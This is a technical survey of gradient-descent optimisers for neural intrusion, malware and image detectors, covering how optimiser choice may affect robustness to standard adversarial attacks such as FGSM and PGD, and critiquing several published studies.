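# Gradient-descent variants for training neural detection models and their effect on adversarial robustness

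## How detection networks are trained and attacked

A detection network is a neural network that decides whether an input contains a target, such as an attack in network traffic, malware in a file, or an object in an image. Engineers set its weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that lowers the network's error on labelled examples. The variants, known as optimisers, differ in how they use the slope of the error to change the weights. Adversarial robustness is a network's ability to keep giving right answers on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool it. Two networks can score the same on ordinary data but differ widely in robustness. The optimiser may account for part of this difference because it helps determine which network training produces.

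Network-intrusion detectors read traffic, often as flows. A flow summarises one exchange between two machines, including how many packets went each way, how large they were and how long the gaps between them lasted. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) represents each flow as 82 numbers. The detector gives each flow a score and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold, which Zaro sets so that about 1% of benign flows raise one. Malware detectors take in a program, usually as a list of features. DREBIN, an Android malware classifier attacked in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019), records whether an app contains each of a long list of permissions, web addresses and code components. DREBIN is a linear classifier, but a neural network can take the same list. Object detectors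 take the pixels of an image and return boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score, so their training has to penalise both badly placed boxes and wrong labels.

### Back-propagation and the update rules

The loss function $\ell(w; x, y)$ measures how far the output of a network with weights $w$ is from the correct label $y$ on input $x$. Training adjusts the weights to make the average loss over the training set small. To do this, the optimiser uses the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Back-propagation computes the gradient by applying the chain rule one layer at a time, starting from the output.

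Write $a_0 = x$ for the input, and let layer $k$ compute $z_k = W_k a_{k-1} + b_k$ and then $a_k = \phi(z_k)$, where $\phi$ is a simple non-linear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The forward pass runs these equations from the first layer to the last, layer $K$, and ends in a loss. The backward pass begins with $d_K = \partial \ell / \partial z_K$ and works towards the input:

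$$d_k = \left(W_{k+1}^{\top} d_{k+1}\right) \odot \phi'(z_k), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_k} = d_k\, a_{k-1}^{\top},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Each layer reuses the result from the layer after it, so a single backward pass yields the gradient for all the weights. One more multiplication, $W_1^{\top} d_1$, gives the gradient with respect to the input. Ordinary training has no use for that last quantity, but an attacker does.

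Both training and attack can be worked by hand for a network with one input feature, $x = 2$, one hidden unit with weight 0.5 and a ReLU, and an output score $s = 3a - 2$ that raises an alarm when it is positive. The hidden unit outputs $a = 1$, so $s = 1$, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 0.73 that the input is malicious. If the input is malicious, the slope of the usual logistic loss with respect to the score is $0.73 - 1 = -0.27$. Multiplying by the output weight gives a slope of $-0.27 \times 3 = -0.81$ at the hidden unit, and therefore $-0.81 \times 2 = -1.61$ for the hidden weight and $-0.81 \times 0.5 = -0.40$ for the input. The optimiser will therefore raise the hidden weight to reduce the loss, while an attacker will lower $x$ to increase it.

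The optimisers all start from the same gradient, $g_t$ at step $t$. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes it on a small random batch of training examples, commonly between 50 and 256 according to Ruder (2016), in *An overview of gradient descent optimization algorithms*, and takes a step proportional to it:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t .$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. SGD struggles where the loss forms a ravine, steep across and shallow along, because it bounces between the walls and creeps along the floor. Momentum damps the bouncing by adding a fraction $\gamma$, usually 0.9, of the previous step:

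$$u_t = \gamma u_{t-1} + \eta\, g_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - u_t .$$

With momentum, gradient components that keep changing sign cancel, while those that keep the same sign build up. If the gradient is constant and the momentum coefficient is $\gamma = 0.9$, the step grows to ten times that of plain SGD.

Adaptive methods give each weight a step size of its own. Adagrad divides by the root of the sum of all past squared gradients of that weight:

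$$G_t = G_{t-1} + g_t^2, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{G_t} + \epsilon_0}\, g_t ,$$

with squares, roots and divisions taken entry by entry. The sum can only grow, so the steps shrink until learning stalls. RMSProp, which Geoffrey Hinton presented in an online lecture and never published as a paper, replaces the sum with a running average that forgets old gradients:

$$v_t = \beta v_{t-1} + (1-\beta) g_t^2, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{v_t} + \epsilon_0}\, g_t ,$$

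typically with $\beta = 0.9$. Adam, from Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, keeps a running average of the gradients as well as of their squares, and corrects both for having started at zero:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) g_t^2,$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon_0} .$$

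The default values are $\eta = 0.001$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\epsilon_0 = 10^{-8}$. The constant $\epsilon_0$ prevents division by zero. The optimiser literature writes it as $\epsilon$, but it is unrelated to the attacker's budget $\epsilon$ below. Kingma and Ba add it outside the square root, while Altinel (2025), in *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers*, puts it inside. The placement matters when gradients are small. For a steady gradient of 0.00001, the first version takes a step of nearly the full learning rate and the second takes about a tenth of it.

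If two weights have gradients of 0.1 and 0.001 and the learning rate is 0.01, SGD moves the first by $0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.001$ and the second by 0.00001. For the first weight, Adam's averages after one step are $m_1 = 0.01$ and $v_1 = 0.00001$. The corrections turn them into $\hat m_1 = 0.1$ and $\hat v_1 = 0.01$, so the step is $0.01 \times 0.1 / \sqrt{0.01} = 0.01$. For the second weight, $\hat m_1 = 0.001$ and $\sqrt{\hat v_1} = 0.001$, so the step is again about 0.01. The table adds the other rules, with every memory starting at zero, and a second step that assumes the gradients repeat.

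| Optimiser | First step, gradient 0.1 | First step, gradient 0.001 | Second step, both weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.001 and 0.00001 |
| Momentum (γ = 0.9) | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.0019 and 0.000019 |
| Adagrad | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0071 |
| RMSProp (β = 0.9) | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.023 |
| Adam (defaults, η = 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

RMSProp's first steps overshoot the learning rate because it lacks Adam's correction for the zero start.

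The adaptive updates thus depend on a gradient's sign and consistency, and hardly at all on its size. If a weight's gradient flips sign from batch to batch, Adam's $\hat m_t$ is small relative to $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ and the weight hardly moves. Setting $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 0$ removes Adam's memory of past gradients, and if $\epsilon_0 = 0$ as well, Adam becomes signGD, $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, \mathrm{sign}(g_t)$. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, use signGD as a stand-in for Adam and RMSProp because its path is much easier to analyse, though they note that sign-based methods generally do poorly at training deep networks.

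SGD and Adam differ more sharply on malware features. The gradient of a first-layer weight is proportional to its input feature, so the weight for a rare permission gets zero gradient on every batch in which no app requests that permission. SGD therefore moves the weight rarely, and in proportion to the gradient. For Adam, Kingma and Ba work out the extreme case in which the gradient has been zero at every step before the current one. The step can then reach $(1-\beta_1)/\sqrt{1-\beta_2}$ times the learning rate, which is about 3.2 times with the default values.

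The choice of optimiser can affect robustness because the training data usually do not determine the weights uniquely. Take a linear detector with score $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and suppose that the second feature is always one hundredth of the first in the data. Every pair of weights with $w_1 + 0.01\, w_2 = 1$ then gives the same scores, including $(1, 0)$, $(0.99, 1)$ and $(0, 100)$, so no test on data with this pattern can distinguish them. If an attacker changes $x_2$ alone by 0.1, however, the score moves by 0 under the first pair, 0.1 under the second and 10 under the third. Ma and colleagues make the more general point that the training objective constrains a network to use relevant information correctly but leaves its use of irrelevant information under-constrained. The starting weights and the optimiser determine which of the settings that fit the data equally well training reaches,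 and SGD and adaptive methods can reach different ones.

### Finding an adversarial example

The attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the input. With $\delta$ for the change and $\epsilon$ for the perturbation budget, the problem is

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \ell(w; x + \delta, y),$$

and the attack succeeds if the network's answer flips from right to wrong. The norm $\|\cdot\|$ fixes what "slightly" means. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature, L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change, and L0 counts how many features have changed at all, which suits yes-or-no malware features. Moving 42 features by 0.2 each is a change of 0.2 in L∞ and of about 1.3 in L2, so a budget means nothing without its norm.

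The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) solves a simplified version of the problem in one step. For a small change the loss is roughly $\ell(w; x, y) + \delta^{\top} \nabla_x \ell(w; x, y)$. Under an L∞ budget the $\delta$ that raises this sum most pushes every feature to its limit in the direction of its own gradient:

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \ell(w; x, y)\right).$$

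FGSM uses the same sign-based update as signGD, but applies it once to the input, to increase the loss instead of reducing it. In the hand-worked network, the input gradient was $-0.40$, so FGSM with a budget of 1 lowers $x$ from 2 to 1. The hidden unit then outputs 0.5, the score falls to $-0.5$, and the network classifies the malicious input as benign.

Since the loss of a deep network bends, a single long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several short ones of length $\alpha$ and returns to the permitted region after each:

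$$x^{(j+1)} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left( x^{(j)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \ell(w; x^{(j)}, y)\right) \right).$$

For the L∞ norm, the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ clips every feature to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) describes PGD as a multi-step version of the basic iterative method (BIM) that starts from a random point inside the budget. The random start helps PGD explore more of the loss surface.

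Both formulas need the network's own gradient, so they are white-box attacks. An attacker without that access can train a substitute model, attack it and try the resulting inputs on the target (a transfer attack), or send inputs to the target and learn from its outputs (a query attack). Zaro ran all three against the same small convolutional network for traffic, trained with Adam on a corrected version of the public CIC-IDS2017 dataset. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, a budget Zaro regards as a stress test rather than a realistic attack, white-box PGD left 22.0% of attack flows detected. PGD transferred from a separately trained network left 75.8%, so testing with that attack alone would have made the network look fairly robust. The query attack, which goes through the features in random order and keeps any change of $\pm\epsilon$ that lowers the score, left 18.7%. Random changes of the same size left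 96.7%, so the damage comes from the direction of the change, not its size.

elShehaby and Matrawy concede that white-box access to a deployed intrusion detector is highly unrealistic, and they cite earlier work that found no concrete evidence of real intruders computing gradients to evade one. White-box attacks are still useful for comparing training methods, because they search for the worst case and do not depend on how well a substitute model matches each network.

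The standard defence puts the attacker's problem inside the training problem. Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, give the objective of adversarial training in its usual form:

$$\min_{w} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D} \left[ \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \ell(w; x + \delta, y) \right],$$

where $D$ is the distribution of the data and $\Delta$ the set of changes that the attacker may make. The inner maximisation has no exact solution for a deep network, so in practice each training step approximates it. The program freezes the weights, runs an attack such as PGD on every example in the batch, computes the gradient of the loss at the perturbed inputs and hands that gradient to the optimiser. Ten PGD steps mean ten extra forward and backward passes for every change of the weights. Many implementations mix clean examples back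 in. SGD or Adam still carries out the outer minimisation, so the choice of optimiser remains open under adversarial training as well. (Sharpness-aware minimisation has a similar nested form but perturbs the weights instead of the inputs.)

### What is different about detection

Researchers developed most of these methods on image classifiers, where any wrong label counts as a success for the attacker. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) observes that attacks on malware and network detectors, by contrast, commonly target the benign class. An intruder gains by making an attack look like normal traffic and has little reason to do the reverse. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) reflects this in its test set, which combines 15,000 perturbed attack flows with 15,000 unmodified benign ones. The test set needs the benign flows because without them there could be no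 false alarms, and precision would be perfect by construction.

The alarm threshold also complicates comparisons. A lower threshold lets fewer perturbed attacks through but causes more false alarms, so one detector can appear more robust than another merely because it raises alarms more readily. Fixing the false-alarm rate, as Zaro does, removes this problem, which remains in comparisons of optimisers that report only overall robust accuracy.

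The budget is also harder to interpret than it is for images, because pixels all share a unit and a range, while traffic features include counts, durations, rates and flags. Researchers usually rescale these features before setting a single $\epsilon$ for all of them. In Zaro's scaling, a budget of 0.2 lets the attacker multiply a typical feature by about 1.9, and a budget of 0.5 by about 5, with wide variation between features. The attacker also cannot control every feature, so Zaro allows changes to only 42 of the 82, roughly those that depend on what the attacker's own machine sends and when. The victim's replies and the protocol flags stay fixed. After each change, the program rounds whole-number features and restores the order of minimum, mean and maximum. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) adds constraints between features. For example, certain network services exist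 only under certain protocols, so changing one entry without the other describes traffic that cannot occur.

Pierazzi and colleagues formalize a more basic problem. A detector receives a feature vector $\varphi(z)$ extracted from a real object $z$, such as an app or a packet capture. The attacks above produce a new vector, but the attacker needs a new object. For software, $\varphi$ is typically neither invertible nor differentiable, so no formula converts the vector back into a working program. The real object must also satisfy four constraints: the attacker must be able to make the change, the program must still do its malicious work, it must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the change must survive routine clean-up such as the removal of dead code. Meeting these constraints alters further features. For example, adding one call to a system function may require parameters and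 imported libraries, each of which can activate entries in the vector that the attacker did not intend to change. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features, and they can raise or lower the detector's score.

A theorem by Pierazzi and colleagues states that a successful attack in feature space, under the constraints that real objects impose, is necessary but not sufficient for a real attack. It is sufficient if the attacker can also produce every permitted feature change in a real object. Digital images come close to meeting that condition because an attacker can set each pixel independently. Malware does not come close, but this gives detectors little protection. Pierazzi and colleagues evaded both DREBIN and a hardened version of it by transplanting code from benign apps into malicious ones, typically within minutes per app.

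A robustness figure from feature space can therefore be too low, where the attack relies on vectors that no file or flow could produce, or too high, where $\epsilon$ excludes changes that a real attacker could easily make, such as adding a large block of harmless code. Zaro tested for impossible vectors by checking eight arithmetic identities that hold for every genuine flow, for instance that bytes per second equals total bytes divided by duration. Between 74% and 93% of the altered flows broke an identity that involved a changed feature. Recomputing the dependent features after every step made little difference at $\epsilon = 0.5$, where the convolutional network's detection rate under the query attack went from 18.7% to 20.7%, within the variation between training runs. So the broken identities had not caused the weakness, at least for this network and dataset, though even a repaired vector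 need not match any real sequence of packets. Nassiri et al. (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, reasonably treat changes to standardised traffic features as evidence about the model and not as proof that each altered flow could exist. Such evidence is enough to test whether one optimiser yields a more fragile network than another, but it does not show how often an intruder would evade detection.

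### Gradient masking

A failed attack does not show that a model is robust. Ennaji and colleagues list gradient masking among the defences, which hides the gradient or makes it inaccurate so that attacks that depend on it stop working, but the adversarial examples may all still exist.

A simple rescaling can make the hand-worked network appear robust to FGSM. Multiplying its output layer by 40 changes the score to $s = 120a - 80$ but leaves every decision the same, because the score still changes sign at the same input. At $x = 2$, the score is now 40, and single-precision arithmetic rounds the probability to exactly 1. The slope of the loss is then zero, as is its sign, so FGSM returns the input unchanged. By this test, the attack success rate drops to zero. Yet lowering $x$ to 1 still defeats the detector, and an attack that follows the raw score instead of the loss finds this example at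 once.

Different optimisers can plausibly produce networks whose weights and scores differ in size, so a gap between two optimisers under FGSM alone might reflect only the scale of the networks' outputs. The choice of architecture raises the same doubt. elShehaby and Matrawy found that intrusion detectors with ReLU units resisted FGSM, PGD and BIM better than detectors with smoother units. They attribute the advantage to gradient masking, since ReLU passes back a gradient of exactly zero for negative inputs. All three attacks depend on gradients, so if this explanation is right, an attack that does not use them might erase the advantage.

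Ennaji and colleagues recount that adaptive attacks, which are designed around a particular defence, eventually broke most proposed defences. A credible measurement of robustness therefore uses iterative attacks with enough steps, several random starts and a loss that does not flatten out, along with transfer or query attacks that need no gradient from the target. If a query attack does better than a white-box one, this suggests that the white-box attack was too weak, since an attacker with full access could have run the query attack too.

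Against Zaro's convolutional network at $\epsilon = 0.2$, the query attack was somewhat more effective than white-box PGD, leaving 90.9% of attack flows detected compared with 97.0%. Gradient masking could explain the gap, but PGD also ran for only ten steps, and the rounding of whole-number features may have undone some of its small changes. Zaro reports the lowest detection rate across all the attacks as the network's robustness, and describes it as the worst case among the attacks tried, since a stronger attack could lower it further.

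## Optimisers compared on intrusion and other tabular data

Rimbawa, Nugroho and Arghanie (2025), in *Optimizer Algorithms Analysis for Intrusion Detection System on Deep Neural Network*, compared eight optimisers for training the same intrusion detector. They used UNSW-NB15, a public dataset of 257,673 labelled traffic records, of which 93,000 are normal and the rest are nine kinds of attack. The network had three hidden layers of 100 ReLU units, and they trained it with each optimiser for ten epochs (passes over the training data) in batches of 100.

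Four of the eight optimisers were SGD, Adagrad, RMSProp and Adam. The other four are variations on the same adaptive idea. Adadelta keeps RMSProp's running average of squared gradients, $v_t$, and adds a running average $D_t$ of the squared changes it has already made to the weight, so that recent changes set the scale of the next one:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\sqrt{D_{t-1} + \epsilon_0}}{\sqrt{v_t + \epsilon_0}}\, g_t .$$

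Adamax replaces Adam's average of squared gradients with a slowly decaying maximum of the gradients' absolute values. Nadam combines Adam with Nesterov momentum, which accounts for where the momentum is about to move the weights. Adafactor saves memory by storing one average of squared gradients for each row and column of a weight matrix, so a 100-by-100 matrix needs 200 averages instead of 10,000.

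Rimbawa and colleagues rank Adam first, Nadam second and Adadelta last, but the differences are small. Validation accuracy averaged over the ten epochs ranges from 96.48% to 97.95%, and Adam leads Nadam by 0.04 percentage points. Missing all 174 worm records in the dataset would lower a detector's accuracy by about 0.07 points, nearly twice that gap.

It is also unclear which optimiser each figure belongs to. The paper gives each optimiser's accuracy at each epoch in one table and the averages in another. The averages are in the same order as the columns they summarise, but only Adamax has the same name in both tables.

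| Average over ten epochs | Tenth epoch | Name in the epoch-by-epoch table | Name in the table of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.95% | 98.02% | Adafactor | Adam |
| 97.91% | 98.05% | Adam | Nadam |
| 97.83% | 97.97% | Adamax | Adamax |
| 97.75% | 97.86% | Nadam | Adafactor |
| 97.56% | 97.68% | Adagrad | SGD |
| 97.54% | 97.40% | SGD | RMSProp |
| 97.30% | 97.43% | Adadelta | Adagrad |
| 96.48% | 97.08% | RMSProp | Adadelta |

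The written discussion agrees with the table of averages. For example, it describes RMSProp's validation accuracy as erratic, but the other table has the erratic values under SGD. The names in the last column are therefore probably the intended ones, and the rest of this section uses them. Adam leads on the average over epochs, but Nadam is slightly ahead by the tenth epoch.

To test whether the differences are real, Rimbawa and colleagues used analysis of variance (ANOVA), which compares the variation between groups with the variation inside them. The F statistic was 34.7, far above the 2.14 needed for significance at the 5% level. However, the ten values in each group come from successive training epochs, not from ten separately trained networks. ANOVA assumes independent observations, but the network at epoch 7 is the network at epoch 6 after one more pass over the data. The variation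 inside a group mostly reflects how much the network was still learning. It is 55 times larger for Adadelta, which climbed from 95.2% to 97.1%, than for Adam, which started near its final level. The test therefore shows that the eight learning curves differ, but not that the ranking would be the same with new random starting weights. Ma and colleagues, by comparison, averaged their image results over three independently initialised networks.

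Tuning is another weak point. Rimbawa and colleagues report no learning rates and acknowledge that they did not search extensively over the optimisers' settings. *Benchmarking Gradient Based Optimizers’ Sensitivity to Learning Rate* (2023), an unreviewed preprint, found popular optimisers highly sensitive to the learning rate on two image datasets. Adadelta's accuracy was still rising when training stopped, as one would expect if its steps were too small, so it may have come last mainly because of its settings.

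Nor did Rimbawa and colleagues attack any of the eight networks. They mention adversarial conditions only as a subject for future research. Their ranking cannot substitute for an attack, because accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold each score falls, whereas robustness depends on how far the input must move to push the score across. For a linear detector with score $s(x) = w^{\top}x + b$ and a threshold of zero, the smallest L∞ change that brings the score to the threshold is

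$$\frac{|s(x)|}{\|w\|_1},$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Two detectors can classify every validation record identically and still differ widely in this ratio. On images, Ma and colleagues found small differences in clean accuracy but far greater robustness in the networks trained with SGD. If intrusion detectors behaved the same way, Adam, in first place here, would give a more fragile network than SGD, in fifth.

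### Back-propagation variants in early neural detectors

Engineers usually choose a detector's optimiser for speed. For example, *Cyber Intrusion Detection by Using Deep Neural Networks with Attack-sharing Loss* (2021) adopts Adam because it converges faster than SGD. The paper argues that the complicated boundary between normal traffic and attacks creates many saddle points and plateaus in the loss surface, which slow SGD down. It also calls Adam "robust". Here "robust" means that Adam tolerates a range of settings, which is unrelated to adversarial robustness.

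Researchers training small neural detectors around 2000 used three older methods that were also designed for speed. Their usual benchmark was KDD Cup 1999, which describes each network connection by 41 features. All three methods compute the gradient by back-propagation, normally over the whole training set at once, but use it differently.

Resilient back-propagation (Rprop) uses only the sign of the gradient and keeps a separate step length for each weight. It multiplies the step by 1.2 if the sign is the same as last time and halves it if the sign has flipped. For example, a weight with an initial step of 0.1 moves by 0.1, 0.12 and 0.144 over three gradients of the same sign. If the sign then flips, the next step is 0.072.

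Rprop works poorly on small random batches. Suppose a weight has a gradient of 0.1 on nine batches and −0.9 on the tenth. The gradients sum to zero, so SGD leaves the weight about where it started. Rprop lengthens its step through the nine agreeing batches and shortens it only once, on the tenth, so the weight ends up almost 19 initial steps from its starting point. RMSProp was designed to fix this problem. It divides each gradient by a running average of gradient size that changes slowly from batch to batch, so the large tenth gradient can still cancel the nine small ones.

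Scaled conjugate gradient (SCG) uses information about curvature. At step $k$ it moves in a direction $p_k$ that combines the new gradient with the previous direction:

$$p_k = -g_k + c_k\, p_{k-1}.$$

The coefficient $c_k$ keeps the new step from undoing progress along the old one. SCG then needs a step length. Older conjugate-gradient methods found it by evaluating the loss at several points along the line, which is slow. SCG instead computes the gradient a short distance $\sigma$ along $p_k$, estimates the curvature from the difference, and sets the step length $\alpha_k$ accordingly:

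$$q_k = \frac{g(w_k + \sigma p_k) - g(w_k)}{\sigma} + \lambda_k p_k, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{-p_k^{\top} g_k}{p_k^{\top} q_k}.$$

The $\lambda_k$ term shortens the step where the curvature estimate is negative or unreliable. The gain over plain gradient descent is easiest to see on a loss that is much steeper in one direction than another, such as $\frac{1}{2}(100 w_1^2 + w_2^2)$. Plain gradient descent diverges along the steep direction if the learning rate exceeds 0.02, so it can shrink $w_2$ by at most 2% per step. Exact conjugate gradients reach the minimum in two steps.

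Levenberg-Marquardt applies to losses that are sums of squared errors. Let $e$ be the list of errors on the training examples and $J$ the matrix of their slopes with respect to the weights. The update is

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \left(J^{\top} J + \mu I\right)^{-1} J^{\top} e .$$

When $\mu$ is large, this is a short step of gradient descent. When $\mu$ is near zero, it is a Gauss-Newton step, which moves to where the errors would be smallest if they changed linearly with the weights. The algorithm typically divides $\mu$ by ten after a step that lowers the loss. If a step does not lower the loss, the algorithm multiplies $\mu$ by ten and tries again. It needs few steps, but each involves a matrix with as many rows and columns as the network has weights. For a network with 41 inputs, 20 hidden units and one output, the matrix is 861 by 861. The network that Rimbawa and colleagues used has over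 20,000 weights between its hidden layers alone, so its matrix would have more than 400 million entries.

These three methods can reach different solutions even where they fit the data equally well. In the earlier linear detector, the second feature is always one hundredth of the first, so any weights with $w_1 + 0.01\,w_2 = 1$ give the same scores. If both weights start at zero and are trained with squared error, every gradient points along $(1, 0.01)$. Gradient descent, SCG and Levenberg-Marquardt stay on that line and finish near $(0.9999, 0.01)$. Rprop uses only the signs of the gradient components, which agree here, so it moves both weights equally and finishes near $(0.99, 0.99)$. The absolute weights sum to about 1.01 in the first case and 1.98 in the second, so by the formula above an attacker needs an L∞ change of 0.99 to cancel a score of 1 from the first detector but only 0.50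 for the second. A deep network starts from random weights and has a far less regular loss, so the calculation shows only that such a gap is possible.

No known study compares Rprop, SCG and Levenberg-Marquardt on KDD-type data and also attacks the trained networks. Gradient-based attacks became a standard test of deep networks only after 2013, when most neural detectors were no longer trained with these methods. Earlier rankings by clean accuracy or training time would be open to the same objection as the ranking on UNSW-NB15.

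### Attacking networks trained with different optimisers

*Assessing Optimizer Impact on DNN Model Sensitivity to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to a direct test. Wang and colleagues compared SGD, RMSProp, Adadelta and Adam on structured data (tables of named features) and unstructured data, under white-box and black-box attack. They presented it as the first study of whether the training optimiser affects a network's sensitivity to adversarial examples, since earlier explanations had concentrated on architecture. Rimbawa and colleagues cite the paper only for its account of how RMSProp sets its step sizes.

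They conclude that the choice of optimiser affects the quality of adversarial examples but not how well the examples transfer between models. In their results, Adam generates better examples on structured data and Adadelta generates better ones on unstructured data. Their abstract does not name the datasets or quantify these effects, so it supports at most a claim about their direction.

The "quality" of an adversarial example could mean, among other things, how often it fools the network or how small a change it makes to the input. *TabAttackBench* (2025), which runs five white-box attacks on four kinds of model and eleven datasets from finance, energy and healthcare, separates effectiveness from imperceptibility and measures the latter by proximity, sparsity, deviation and sensitivity. An attack can score well on one of these measures and badly on another. FGSM, for instance, shifts every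 feature that has a non-zero gradient, so it can alter many features while changing each only slightly. A higher success rate would suggest that the attacked network is less robust only if the attack budgets were equal.

It is also unclear whether the finding is about the optimiser that trains the model or the one that generates the adversarial examples. Wang and colleagues say that Adam does better "when training models and generating adversarial examples". The Carlini-Wagner attack, one of the five in *TabAttackBench*, normally uses Adam for its search, whatever optimiser trained the target model. Yin and Wang (2020), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with the Adam Optimizer*, also use Adam in an attack on image models.

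If the same optimiser does both jobs in every trial, we cannot separate the two effects. The following invented attack success rates show why.

| Training optimiser | Attack optimiser | If only training matters | If only the attack matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | SGD | 60% | 60% |
| SGD | Adam | 60% | 80% |
| Adam | SGD | 80% | 60% |
| Adam | Adam | 80% | 80% |

In the third column, Adam has produced a weaker network. In the fourth, the networks are equally weak and Adam is only better at searching, so a defender would gain nothing by retraining with SGD. An experiment limited to the first and last rows records 60% and 80% in both columns, so the two middle rows are needed to distinguish these cases. With four optimisers, a full design has sixteen combinations, and an experiment that always pairs an optimiser with itself covers four of them. Wang and colleagues' conclusion, as worded,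 is consistent with either the full or the paired design.

Adam could plausibly work better for attacks on tabular data, even if it has no effect on the trained network. Gradients can differ greatly in size from one tabular feature to another. An attack that follows the raw gradient hardly moves the features with small gradients, while Adam moves all features about equally. Under an L∞ budget, where every feature should go to its limit, equal steps get there sooner. Under an L2 budget, the raw gradient is the better direction, so Adam's equal steps would make the attack less effective. PGD in its usual L∞ form already takes equal steps through the sign function, so changing its optimiser should matter less.

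If the result on transfer concerns the optimiser used in training, an intruder who trains a substitute network would not need to know which one the defender had used, and the defender could not block transferred examples by switching to another. But the finding of no effect was reported without figures, so there may be a difference too small for the experiment to detect. Later work by the same first author complicates the other reading, that the result concerns the optimiser inside the attack. In *AB-FGSM*, Wang, Liu and colleagues build an iterative version of FGSM around AdaBelief, a relative of Adam that takes larger steps when the gradient is close to its own recent average, and they report high transfer rates compared with existing attacks. Both results can hold if the optimiser that trains the network has little effect on transfer and the one inside the attack has more. The 2019 finding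 may also not extend to AdaBelief, which was not among the four optimisers tested.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested the same four optimisers on intrusion detection in *Adversarial Example Attack Analysis of Low-Dimensional Industrial Control Network System Dataset*. Their natural-gas dataset records traffic in an industrial control system. Such networks have a fairly fixed layout, so the data contain few features, and Zhou and colleagues doubted that findings from data with many features would apply to it.

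Zhou and colleagues found that the optimiser affects how strong adversarial examples are in a white-box attack, which they measured with their own index, the "Year-to-Year Loss Rate". This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that the optimiser matters on structured data. However, Zhou and colleagues describe the effect as a property of the adversarial examples, not of the trained detector. They also do not say in their abstract which of the four optimisers performed best, so it cannot confirm that Adam is the one to worry about.

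Their black-box tests compared different types of model. The adversarial examples had some success against every type they tried, including decision trees, random forests, support vector machines and logistic regression, and a recurrent neural network resisted best. The tests do not show whether the same model would resist better if trained with a different optimiser.

Together, the two studies make it likely that the optimiser matters at some stage of a white-box attack on tabular data. Neither gives good grounds for recommending SGD over Adam for training a detector. That would require a study that changed the training optimiser while keeping the attack fixed, and compared the networks at the same false-alarm rate.

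No study from 2025 or 2026 was found that compares how optimisers affect the adversarial robustness of an intrusion or malware detector. Ennaji and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had studied attacks on structured data, such as network traffic, much less than attacks on images and text. Existing studies have mostly varied other factors. *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks* (2025) changes the number of layers in an intrusion detector, and elShehaby and Matrawy changed its activation functions. *Adversarial Training for Deep Learning-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) showed that three attacks sharply degrade a deep detector, then varied the share of adversarial examples in its training data.

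The amount of computing needed is unlikely to explain the gap. The network that Rimbawa and colleagues trained is small by current standards, and ten random starts for each of their eight optimisers would mean eighty short training runs. Most of the extra work would be tuning each optimiser's learning rate separately and then attacking all eighty networks with the same white-box and query attacks. The query attack would be particularly important because different optimisers may produce networks whose output scores differ in size, and a gradient attack that stalls on large scores could make one optimiser look safer than it is.

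## What can be proved in linear and two-layer models

The comparison missing for intrusion detectors is easy to make for a linear model, because a short calculation gives both the weights an optimiser reaches and the smallest input change that causes a misclassification. Proofs also exist for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, under stronger assumptions. All these results assume idealised data rather than real traffic or malware, so they can show how an optimiser could make a detector fragile but not how often it does.

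### Distance to the decision boundary

Take again a linear detector with score $s(x) = w^{\top}x + b$ and a threshold of zero. An input change $\delta$ moves the score by $w^{\top}\delta$. The dual norm of the weights is the largest movement that the attacker can get per unit of change:

$$\|w\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\| \le 1} w^{\top}\delta .$$

Since $|w^{\top}\delta| \le \|w\|_*\,\|\delta\|$, no change smaller than $|s(x)| / \|w\|_*$ can bring the score to zero. The $\delta$ that attains the maximum, with the right sign and scaled to that length, does exactly that. The distance from $x$ to the decision boundary is therefore

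$$\frac{|s(x)|}{\|w\|_*} .$$

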